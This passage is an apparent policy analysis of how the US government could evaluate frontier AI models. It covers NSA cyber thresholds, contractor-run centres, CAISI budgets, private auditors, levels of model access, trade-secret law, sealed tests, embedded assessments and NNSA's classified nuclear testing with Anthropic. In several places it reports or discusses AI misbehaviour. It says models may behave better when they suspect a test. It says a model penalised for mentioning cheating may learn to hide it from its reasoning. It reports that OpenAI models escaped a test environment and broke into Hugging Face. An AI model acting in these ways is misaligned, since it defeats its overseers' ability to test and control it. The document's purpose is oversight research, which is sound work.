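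A model whose cyber abilities reach a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before offering the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer can decline, because section 3 rules out using the order to create a licensing or preclearance requirement.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes. The order is less clear about the director's role. All three departments develop the tests, so the director does not set the standard alone. Under the order, the director makes "such a determination" in consultation with other officials, but because the phrase follows a reference to determining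 the threshold, it could mean that the director chooses the threshold, decides which models cross it, or does both.

If the director does both, the objection is good. A threshold set too high would produce few visible failures, because the models it missed would never get closer testing. Consulting other officials might catch an obvious error, but they all work for the same administration.

Section 3 covers only hacking, which the NSA knows well. A model that gave excellent advice on biological weapons but was poor at breaking into computers would fall outside the definition, as would one that deceived its operators. S. 2938 would require Energy Department testers to look for both.

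The NSA also has a stake as a user of the models, which gives it a reason to finish testing them quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum, signed three days after the order, that directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

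The Congressional Research Service also notes that the order relies on existing budgets, and that the scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out, the definition is narrow or the review is too short. Participation may not be entirely voluntary in practice, despite the wording of section 3. The same briefing mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities, and a developer that knows this may hesitate to refuse a request from the NSA.

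### Contractor-run centers, existing and new

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to bring in FFRDCs as third-party assessors to check the NSA's verdicts. It names four candidates: MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and centers run by the non-profits MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. The procedure would resemble FedRAMP, the government's system for approving cloud computing services. The FFRDC would do the assessment, and federal agencies would still make the final decision.

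The four centers could start sooner than any other public option, because they already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the centers would have no stake in the result, since their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work and they don't depend on developers for funding.

That covers only independence from the developer. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, and the proposal lists the centers' existing work with the agencies in charge of the benchmarks as an advantage. A center that found the NSA's threshold badly chosen would have to tell a client so. An Energy Department laboratory would be further removed, as Sandia was from the Navy in the Iowa case, because section 3 gives that department no role in setting the standard.

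The existing centers' expertise is also open to question, partly because another Federation of American Scientists paper describes the Software Engineering Institute's AI work as focused on defence and not on comprehensive evaluation of frontier models. That paper proposes a new FFRDC at the Commerce Department. A department may create an FFRDC only if existing sources can't meet its need, so anyone proposing a new one has to argue that the existing ones fall short. Both papers' assessments could still be right, since the Software Engineering Institute may be able to check a hacking benchmark without being ready to test a model for deception.

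The new center would be the National AI Laboratory. Pay is the strongest argument for it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap that applies to the vast majority of federal workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. An FFRDC can pay more than the civil service, but it would still struggle to match those offers. The proposal compares the full laboratory with the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million, or roughly $186,000 per employee to cover both salaries and overheads.

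The proposal therefore relies on other attractions, mainly public service, interesting problems and the freedom to publish. According to the proposal, many top researchers have looked for university posts despite much lower salaries. These attractions could plausibly draw researchers, but that depends on the laboratory's daily work. Researchers who gave up industry pay for the freedom to publish could publish little if most of their tests were classified, as they would be under S. 2938 or the executive order.

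A prototype with a few dozen researchers and support staff would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Even a prototype would take time to set up, because Commerce would have to publish at least three notices over 90 days, get its plan through a review by the White House's procurement office, choose an operator and sign a sponsoring agreement. Commerce's existing FFRDC, the cybersecurity center that MITRE runs, took 17 months from the first notice in April 2013 to the contract in September 2014.

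Commerce must also have enough expertise of its own to judge the laboratory's work, and the proposal gives that job to CAISSI. CAISSI would therefore still need repair even with a new laboratory, because a weak supervisor could not tell good work from bad.

The proposed mission is a more serious problem. The laboratory would evaluate models, but also support exports of American AI and help to keep American companies "the trusted source for global AI solutions". A finding that a leading American model deceives its users would hurt the exports the laboratory was supposed to promote. The government could avoid this conflict by leaving export promotion to another part of the Commerce Department, but an administration that cares more about exports than evaluation might then be less willing to support the laboratory.

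### CAISSI and UK AISI

CAISI already evaluates frontier models, on a very small budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the annual budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, which implies that UK AISI receives about $80 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists also gives $10 million, for mid-2025, but describes it as roughly one-tenth of the British budget, which implies about $100 million. The often-quoted £100 million (about $125 million) is UK AISI's initial funding, not a yearly budget, so comparing it with CAISI's annual $10 million exaggerates the gap. On any of these figures, the United States, home to Anthropic and OpenAI, spends far less on its institute than Britain does.

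An evaluator's budget affects its results as well as the number of tests it can run. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes experiments that raised the limit on how much computing power an AI agent could use during a test, which changed the agents' measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. In March 2026 the institute had already published results suggesting that modest limits understate what models can do on cyber tasks. An evaluator that can't afford long runs will therefore tend to underestimate what models can do, which is worse than overestimating it because it gives false reassurance.

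CAISSI's legal position is weak too. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to put the center into law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Until Congress passes such a law, an administration can rename the center, move it or shrink it without anyone's approval. The center has already lost two directors this year and stopped publishing its evaluations. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that three of CAISSI's senior officials would answer to two White House officials. This could give CAISSI more influence and perhaps more money, but it would also put the testers closer to people who might want a particular result.

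CAISI does not have a right to see a model. NIST signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public reporting. UK AISI also began by testing models that developers had volunteered.

This is the easiest of CAISSI's weaknesses to fix, because Congress can give a legal power to any institution. The clauses in S. 2938 that make participation compulsory name the Energy Department, but they would also work if they named CAISSI. Expertise is much harder to legislate. The Federation of American Scientists credits CAISSI with rigorous evaluations and strong credibility with industry, despite its budget, and a new program elsewhere would have to develop both.

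The Federation of American Scientists recommends 80–150 technical staff, $155–275 million in setup funding and $67–155 million a year in operating funding for a center that could handle the most severe risks. Much of the difficulty is secure computing, since some tests require the evaluator to host the model's weights and protect them from foreign governments. The proposal would keep the center in the civil service but use special hiring rules and retention bonuses to compete for staff. It allows more than 18 months for the center to reach full strength, so expanding the existing center, CAISI, would take about as long as founding a new FFRDC, but CAISI could keep testing in the meantime.

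### How many people the work would take

A rough, illustrative calculation helps show whether these budgets are about the right size. If four developers each release a model every six weeks, that makes 4 × 52/6, or about 35 models a year. If each model needs 30 days of testing, the average number under test at once is 35 × 30/365, or about 2.9. With 12 people on each test, the evaluator needs about 35 testers.

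Six weeks is a plausible interval between releases. In the discussion of Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov refers to Opus 4.5 through 4.8, Opus 5.0 and 5.5, Mythos 5, and Fable 5.0 and 5.2. Those are nine models since November 2025, when the first came out, or about one every six weeks from a single developer, not counting its smaller models. Other developers may be slower or faster. Six developers signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI safety in September 2026. If all six released models at this rate, the evaluator would face 52 models a year and need about 51 testers.

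Some releases may need less work. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with further training, not a new model. If half of the 35 models were updates that needed only ten days each, 23 testers would be enough. But the short check could miss something important that a modest update changed.

An evaluator with exactly 35 testers would also have to shorten its tests in the busiest weeks, even if 35 were enough on average. If release dates were independent of each other, five or more of the 35 models would be under test at once about one-sixth of the time, and five tests need 60 people. Real releases probably cluster more than that, because developers try to answer their rivals. The evaluator also needs people to write new tests, since models are improving quickly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of model capabilities grew almost twice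 as fast over the latest two years as over the two before.

At the Software Engineering Institute's average of $186,000 per person, 35 testers would cost $6.5 million a year. CAISSI's $10 million could cover that, leaving $3.5 million for computing and everything else. But the expansion proposal's yearly budget, which includes computing, security and support, works out to between $840,000 and $1 million per technical employee. At that rate, 35 testers would cost roughly $29–36 million, about three times what CAISSI has. The higher estimate is probably more accurate for frontier models, given how much computing power a fair test now uses.

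An FFRDC would also take 18 months to set up, and in that time the four developers in the example would release about 52 models. Another institution would have to test those models, even if the government prefers an FFRDC in the long run.

### Private evaluators and auditors

Private evaluators can begin as soon as a developer signs a contract, and some get extensive access to the developer's internal information. METR, a non-profit research group, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research in the autumn of 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and freely state its highest-level conclusions, so readers know what METR concluded and that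 they can't check it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. But this access is voluntary, and the company can withdraw it.

The White House has also turned to private auditors. Its voluntary accord with six developers, the Accord on Super Intelligence, came out of a meeting with Trump on 29 September 2026. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the six had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so each company will have picked its auditor before those standards are settled. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White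 House AI task force* that the government may also let industry leaders set up their own organisation for safety and security standards. The developers would then pay the auditors and write the rules they apply.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent verification organisation as a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria for safety and trustworthiness. A separate authority would decide which organisations qualify and could withdraw their licences. The attraction for a government is that it gets more testers without having to hire them on civil service pay.

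Several states have passed laws on such bodies, but most of these laws require very little. California will let organisations apply for official status as verifiers but won't require developers to use them. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five verifiers, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. Illinois goes furthest by requiring large frontier developers, from 2028, to undergo a yearly audit of catastrophic risks by competent and financially independent auditors. This gives Illinois more legal power over developers than CAISSI has, though a yearly audit is infrequent for a developer that releases a model every six weeks.

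Kalkar and colleagues support the general idea but doubt that the field is ready. The pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and existing contractors. People with such close ties tend to worry about the same risks and overlook the same ones. To reduce developers' control over evaluations, Kalkar and colleagues recommend separating funding from the choice of evaluator and giving a neutral authority the power to settle disputes over access. They work for evaluation organisations, which could gain from a market in verification, but they strongly criticise the form that market is taking.

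The warning about the small hiring pool also applies to public laboratories. CAISSI, an FFRDC and a private auditor would all be trying to hire the same people, perhaps a few hundred, most of whom have friends at the developers. A government salary would remove their financial ties to the developers but wouldn't change the outlook they share. Outsiders caught some of the errors at the weapons laboratories, so any evaluator should probably recruit some of its staff from other fields.

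Kalkar and colleagues also want verifiers to examine products in use, because the same model can be harmless when it drafts emails and harmful when it screens job applicants. They are right that testing the model alone can't show whether a particular use is harmful. But checking every important use would take so much work that a public laboratory would have no staff left to test for weapons and cyberattack risks. Private verifiers are better suited to this work because there could be many of them, each specialising in an industry.

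Two federal proposals from the summer of 2026 would combine public and private evaluators. A discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have CAISSI license private verifiers to assess frontier models twice a year. The FRONTIER AI Act would require large developers to be assessed every six months by verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. CAISSI would then shift some of its time from testing models to judging other testers.

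This arrangement suits CAISSI's size better than full responsibility for every model, but it works only if CAISSI keeps testing some models itself. An agency that only reads auditors' reports will gradually lose the ability to tell when one is wrong. In the illustrative caseload, repeating the full 30-day test on one model in five would occupy about seven people. Even a $10 million center could do that if Congress gave it a right of access to the models it chose to check. CAISSI would have to choose the models itself, and neither the developer nor the auditor should know its choices in advance.

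## Getting access to models and protecting what developers hand over

A right to choose which models to check would achieve little if CAISSI could then only query them, as any customer can. Developers can give outsiders several levels of access to a model. Deeper access lets evaluators answer questions they couldn't otherwise, but the developer also risks losing more.

### From the public interface to a desk in the building

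The most limited form of access is the public interface, meaning the website or API that customers pay for. Testing through it shows what an ordinary user could get the model to do and how easily a clever prompt gets past its refusals. The developer risks almost nothing by allowing this once the model is on sale. But refusals hide what the model is capable of. If it declines a hundred questions about growing dangerous viruses, the evaluator learns that the safeguards held, but not whether the model knew the answers.

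Before release, evaluators often get a similar connection to an unfinished version, which the developer may keep changing. In April 2026, UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that this left the public with only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

To measure ability directly, the evaluator needs a version whose safeguards the developer has reduced or removed. Developers frequently give CAISI such versions, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The public version is also useful for comparison. If, say, the unprotected model answers 80 of the hundred virus questions correctly and the public one answers 4, the model has the knowledge and the safeguards block most of it. The developer's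 risk is that someone could steal the login and use a model with few or no safeguards.

Most frontier models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but developers commonly show customers only a summary of them. The full reasoning text can reveal that a wrong answer came from a misread question, or that the model reached the right answer but didn't give it. Access to this text is the first level of access that helps much with detecting misalignment, because a model may write that it seems to be in a test. Developers guard the text because a rival can train a model on it to copy skills that were expensive to develop.

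An evaluator with the weights can train the model a little further to see whether that brings out an ability it seemed to lack. The evaluator can also examine the model's internal activity for knowledge that its answers don't reveal. The developer can't change or withdraw the evaluator's copy, so someone can repeat the test a year later. But anyone who steals the weights has the whole product. At one byte each, an illustrative trillion weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized disk. A developer can allow some of this work without handing over the weights by letting evaluators run training and inspection jobs on its own machines.

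Training records include the data, the rules for rewarding the model, its earlier versions and the logs of what went wrong. They help to explain why a model behaves as it does. For example, if a model's reasoning text never mentions cheating, that is reassuring unless the developer penalised the model for mentioning it, because the model may then have learned to leave it out. The records may be even more sensitive than the weights, because a stolen model goes out of date within months, while a good training method can still be used to build the next one.

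Other questions are about the company more than the model, such as whether anyone reads the warnings that the monitoring software raises, and how much an AI agent may do inside the company without a person's approval. An evaluator can best answer these from inside the company, by talking to staff and looking at live systems. Developers worry that a visitor will also learn secrets unrelated to the assessment.

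Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, which depend partly on access and partly on how much the auditor has to trust what the developer says. They place the best current practice at the first level. The second, their near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more non-public information and covers the company as a whole. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider neither the third nor the fourth level feasible yet. Any evaluator's verdict today therefore depends partly on trust in the developer.

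### What the law protects and who can leave

The lightest legal instrument is a memorandum of understanding. It records what the parties intend to do, usually without binding them, so either can leave more or less at will. It protects trade secrets only if the parties add a confidentiality agreement.

Federal law fills part of that gap. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The Freedom of Information Act also lets agencies withhold such secrets from journalists or rivals who request them. But the Trade Secrets Act applies mainly to federal employees, and the staff at Los Alamos work for a contractor, so a developer that sends a model there has to rely much more on the contract and the nondisclosure agreements.

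A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and buildings, but it can't give the partner money. Either side can normally end the agreement by giving written notice. The CRADA statute forbids the laboratory to disclose trade secrets it gets from the partner. It also allows the laboratory to withhold, for up to five years, results that would count as confidential business information if the partner had supplied them. Developers would welcome that protection, but it could keep an evaluation from being published, because a developer could argue that an embarrassing test result is confidential business information. The two sides should agree on what the laboratory will publish before testing begins.

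A developer can also pay for the work. The Energy Department's laboratories take outside customers through Strategic Partnership Projects, and the customer covers the full cost. These contracts can give the customer control over the data it pays for, so they protect secrets well. But they are a poor basis for a credible verdict, because the developer decides what work to order and can end it by stopping payment.

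Under a law that compels access, as S. 2938 would, the developer cannot leave, and only Congress or a court can end the arrangement. Congress has to treat trade secrets more carefully in such a law than a contract would require, because the company has not agreed to the terms. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data on its pesticides and objected when a new law let the agency disclose some of it. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property under the Constitution, so the government might owe compensation for disclosing data that it had promised to keep secret. It owed nothing for data that Monsanto submitted after the law made clear that the agency could disclose it. If Congress wants an evaluator to publish its findings, it should therefore say so in the law from the start, because the government may have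 to pay compensation if an official promises secrecy first.

### The agreements the government has

The Energy Department's laboratories do not normally have to negotiate with developers. Under the U.S. Department of Energy's 2024 *Memorandum of Understanding* with NIST, the Commerce Department leads those negotiations for both departments. The Energy Department leads classified and unclassified tests for nuclear and radiological threats, as well as tests for chemical and biological threats. Commerce leads unclassified tests, including those for loss of control. Having Commerce lead negotiations for both departments is efficient, but if CAISI loses access to a model, the nuclear weapons laboratories probably lose it too.

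The memorandum creates no legal obligations and transfers no money between the departments, and either can withdraw on 30 days' notice. It also does not settle how a developer's secrets may pass from NIST to a weapons laboratory. If that information needs protection, the departments' lawyers have to negotiate a separate agreement.

The memorandum should still formally be in force. Its latest dated signature is from 22 August 2024 and its term is five years, so it expires in August 2029 unless somebody ends it sooner. It mentions President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the departments signed it under statutory powers. In November 2026, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's official web page, still listed joint work with the Energy Department on evaluations among its tasks,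 which suggests the relationship has survived. But because the memorandum isn't binding, its formal status matters less than whether the two departments actually share models and results, which outsiders can't see.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow the government to test their models before and after release. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 such evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. According to NIST's announcement, the agreements also support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across government may take part. A developer therefore has to consider who besides CAISI may handle its model.

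The center had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson told Axios that these partnerships reflected "updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026), which are among the least binding kinds of agreement. NIST writes that the agreements drive "voluntary product improvements", so a developer is free to ignore what the testers find.

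Within a week the announcement had vanished from the Commerce Department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that the White House requested the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order that President Trump planned to sign. The agreements probably still stand, since Gold wrote in August of CAISI's "existing agreements" and the center's November page still lists making voluntary agreements with developers as one of its jobs. But the announcement did not include the agreements' text, so readers can't tell how much notice a developer must give before leaving, or which agencies may see its secrets. The White House finalised the executive order's voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to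 CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

A government can interrupt a public laboratory's access to models even if it has not signed the access agreement. In late September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that UK AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the British institute and reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). UK AISI has about three times CAISI's staff and a much bigger budget, but its access still depended on the goodwill of a few foreign companies and of the government that has power over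 them.

### Sealed tests, from faces to AI models

NIST has a much older method, developed in its work on face recognition, for testing products whose workings the makers want to keep secret. A vendor sends NIST a compiled software library, which computers can run but which doesn't easily reveal the original code. NIST runs it on its own machines using sequestered test data, which are photographs the vendor has never seen, and publishes the error rates under the vendor's name. After delivering the library, the vendor can't help its software with difficult cases or withdraw access partway through the test.

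The method can produce unwelcome results. In 2019, NIST researchers reported on 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers. Many mistook one person for another more often when the faces were Asian or African American than when they were white, often by a factor of 10 to 100.

Sealed tests also measure rare errors cheaply. If a collection has n photographs, each of a different person, it contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the software should not declare any of them a match. With 10,000 photographs, that makes about 50 million pairs. Software that wrongly matches one pair in a million will then produce about 50 errors, which is enough for a reasonable estimate. (It is somewhat less precise than 50 million separate trials would give, because each photograph appears in many pairs.)

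NIST extended this approach to other kinds of AI in July 2026 with its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Under NIST's (2026) plan, an outside organisation can contribute a dataset that nobody else can get and a useful task to perform on it. Developers can submit models, which NIST tests in order of arrival. NIST then publishes each model's scores by name, with a measure of their uncertainty. The main difference from the face recognition tests is that outsiders supply the data. This lets NIST cover subjects for which it has no data of its own, but it has to trust that the contributor has kept the data private.

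The program is still small. It launched with results from one model and three tests, which concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genetic data and events in videos. None of these tests measures a dangerous capability, though NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks and to include some sensitive government data. In its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, NIST promises to protect submitted models as controlled unclassified information, the government's label for material that is sensitive but not classified. That is probably enough for a specialised model from a university, but the developer of a frontier model would want much more protection because the model's weights would be a target for foreign intelligence services.

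Sealed tests are well suited to scoring capabilities because the tasks have right answers, every vendor's model gets the same tasks, and nobody can train on them beforehand. But NIST warns that a model's results on these tasks may not carry over to new data.

Misalignment is much harder to test this way. Unlike face recognition software run by NIST, a frontier model may recognise a fixed list of tasks as a test and behave better because of it. An evaluator who sees only the answers cannot tell an honest model from one that is being careful because it suspects a test. The evaluator also needs to follow up odd answers, perhaps by changing the situation, reading the model's reasoning or asking how the developer trained it, which is impossible with only a compiled library and a file of test data. Some misbehaviour may also appear only during long tasks in which the model has real tools and permissions,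 and such tasks are difficult to reproduce in a sealed test.

### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one in which evaluators have access to systems, staff and documents comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. The evaluators typically work in the developer's offices. This can be safer for the developer than remote access, because the developer can show them sensitive material on guarded machines without letting a copy leave the building.

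The first trials were modest. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The investigators worked inside the company but saw much less than an employee could have. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

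Charnock and colleagues point to nuclear power and banking, where on-site inspection is routine. American nuclear regulations require a power plant to give the government's resident inspectors the same unfettered access as its regular employees. They also forbid plant staff from announcing an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to. Federal examiners of national banks may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. These inspectors have a legal right to enter, whereas METR and Redwood were there by invitation.

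The paper suggests that developers could protect their secrets by supervising evaluators, but this could undermine the rule against announcing inspectors. A supervisor would soon learn what the evaluators suspected and could warn colleagues before the evaluators reached the evidence. The paper's other safeguards seem to compromise independence less. Developers could vet evaluators, keep them away from unrelated work, limit what they take off the premises, and make them wait before joining a rival company.

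Banking also shows that access alone does not fix problems. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. Depositors did not know this because examiners' reports are confidential. To avoid this outcome, Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work continuously, publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body. The developer could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the redactions mattered to the conclusions.

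Redactions may be hard to keep narrow. For example, when METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the company removed from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Evidence of how AI speeds up research also shows how to do it, so the most convincing evidence will often be the most useful to a rival. A developer could therefore remove the core of the argument even when applying a fair redaction rule in good faith.

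A second reader could reduce this problem. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors share full reports with the company's board and, in some cases, with regulators, while the public gets a redacted version. Staff at a public laboratory could act as second readers, examining the unredacted evidence under a legal duty of secrecy and publishing a short opinion on whether it supports the conclusion. This would resemble Livermore's reviews of Los Alamos, but without the separate calculations, and would take far fewer people than repeating the assessment. The laboratory would still need the developer's consent or legal authority to see the evidence.

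### Whose computers run the tests

Most outside tests run on the developer's computers. The weights stay there, the developer's engineers keep the model working properly, and the evaluator has to guard only its own test questions. Those are hard to guard because each question passes through the developer's systems, where staff could record it, so a single run can spoil a secret test. The pattern of questions also reveals what the evaluator is worried about. The evaluator has little way to confirm that the model it is testing is the one the developer will release.

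If the laboratory runs the model on its own computers, the developer can't watch the tests, and the laboratory can repeat them later without asking permission. But the laboratory then has to protect the weights from spies, thieves and its own staff, and one leak could give every other developer a good reason to refuse the next request. OpenAI has already accepted a version of this risk by placing models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos.

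The laboratory also needs enough computing power. In the 2024 memorandum, the Energy Department agreed to make its "best effort" to accommodate Commerce's requests for time on its supercomputers, but it did not reserve any time. The laboratory may also need the software developers build around their models, which helps the models use tools and manage long tasks. A laboratory that receives the weights without that software may underestimate what the model can do.

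A compromise is to run the test in a sealed environment that neither side can look into. Some chips can keep data encrypted in memory while they work on it and give both parties evidence of which program is running. The developer would load its weights, the laboratory would load its questions, and only the agreed scores would come out. This extends the face recognition arrangement by hiding the model from the laboratory as well. Both sides would have to trust the chip's maker, and somebody would still have to check that the developer loaded the right model. A sealed environment would suit scored tests better than open-ended investigation, because an investigator needs to read what the model wrote.

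A public laboratory will probably need more than one of these arrangements. It can run hacking exercises on the developer's computers if its staff can easily write new ones. The developer's own systems are often the best place to look for misalignment, because the model works there with real tools and permissions, and the evaluator can study its ordinary behaviour without staging a test. Questions that took specialists a year to write are better kept on the laboratory's own machines or in a sealed environment. Questions that contain nuclear weapons secrets cannot go to a developer's ordinary servers.

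## Working with classified information

A separate US secrecy law for nuclear weapons information limits who can run the hardest tests of a frontier model's nuclear knowledge. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 continued the Manhattan Project's strict controls and named the protected information Restricted Data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*. The term now covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the nuclear materials they need, and on the use of those materials to produce energy, except data that officials have declassified.

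Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is often described as "born classified" because its definition includes information that no official has yet reviewed. In 1979, the government persuaded a judge to block a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, although the author had no access to secret files. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

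The Energy Department's current rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), presumes that new information fitting the definition of Restricted Data is classified until the department's classification director decides. But if a private person produced the information without a government contract, only the energy secretary or deputy secretary can classify it. They must do so in writing, and the department must publish a notice that it has made such a decision. A developer's physicist who writes a test question from textbooks has therefore probably not created Restricted Data.

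That question would also be a weak test, because the main worry is that a model could supply what the textbooks leave out, and only someone who knows the secret can tell whether it has. If weapons scientists write an answer key, the key is Restricted Data, and the developer's ordinary staff can't see it. A weapons scientist can't informally mark the answers for them either. The rule forbids people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the "technical accuracy" of suspected secrets they find in published sources, and marking a model's answer as correct would reveal the same information.

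Graders of the most informative nuclear tests therefore need a security clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation, and a specific reason to see the information. Developers can still test a good deal themselves, because the rule presumes that basic science, most civilian reactor technology and general descriptions of how nuclear materials are made are unclassified.

Outside the nuclear field, the government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a developer is free to write and grade its own hacking tests. The NSA's benchmarks are secret because the government chose to classify them.

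### What NNSA and Anthropic exchanged

NNSA began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA's experts tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet, and that the pilot later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Because the model ran in that environment, NNSA did not have to send its questions to the company.

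After a year of this, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that help distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories much as a spam filter sorts email.

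The two sides then had to check that the classifier worked. NNSA couldn't share its classified material, and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations, so Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic made changes in response and repeated the process.

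Anthropic gave NNSA the model and the results on artificial prompts, and NNSA returned the indicators, some example prompts and its feedback. This probably worked because the classifier only has to recognise what somebody is trying to do. It doesn't need the information NNSA had to protect, which is whether an answer about weapons is correct. For the same reason, the classifier's accuracy doesn't measure how much Claude knows. Anthropic's announcement describes the safeguard but doesn't give the results of NNSA's own tests of the model, so the public didn't learn about the capability that made the safeguard necessary.

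### How well the classifier worked

In the test that Anthropic published in August 2025, the classifier flagged 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct.

These figures also imply that the test contained few benign prompts. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, which were 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 per cent of the whole set, so about 73 per cent of the prompts (3.8/5.2) were harmful. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, there were more than 300 prompts, so only about 80 were benign. A classifier that wrongly flags almost 4 per cent of benign conversations would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. The sample was too small to support Anthropic's view that the result suggests the classifier would not flag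 legitimate discussions.

Even a much lower error rate would matter, because real attempts to get help with nuclear weapons are rare. Suppose a million conversations include 20 such attempts, and the classifier wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest. It would catch about 19 of the 20 attempts but also flag about 1,000 innocent conversations, so 98 per cent of its flags would be wrong.

The classifier produced some false positives when Anthropic tried it on a share of Claude's real traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second program, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled them harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately suspicious test prompts from Anthropic staff who didn't know it was running. This is mildly reassuring, but such prompts are probably easier to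 catch than those of a careful spy. Anthropic judged that the classifier performed well on real traffic but gave no error rates for that traffic.

The arrangement between NNSA and Anthropic is a good example of how to share a safeguard without revealing classified information. Anthropic planned to offer its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The arrangement is less useful as an example of how to publish an evaluation, because NNSA was helping Anthropic improve its product and did not publish its own judgement.

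### What secrecy costs

Classified testing needs people who both understand frontier models and hold a clearance, and few do. A clearance normally requires US citizenship and an investigation, and it brings restrictions. For example, anyone with access to Restricted Data must submit work that might contain it for official review before releasing it. If 300 people could evaluate a frontier model well, 60 per cent of them were US citizens, and a quarter of those would accept the investigation and restrictions, 45 people would be available for all the classified AI testing in the country.

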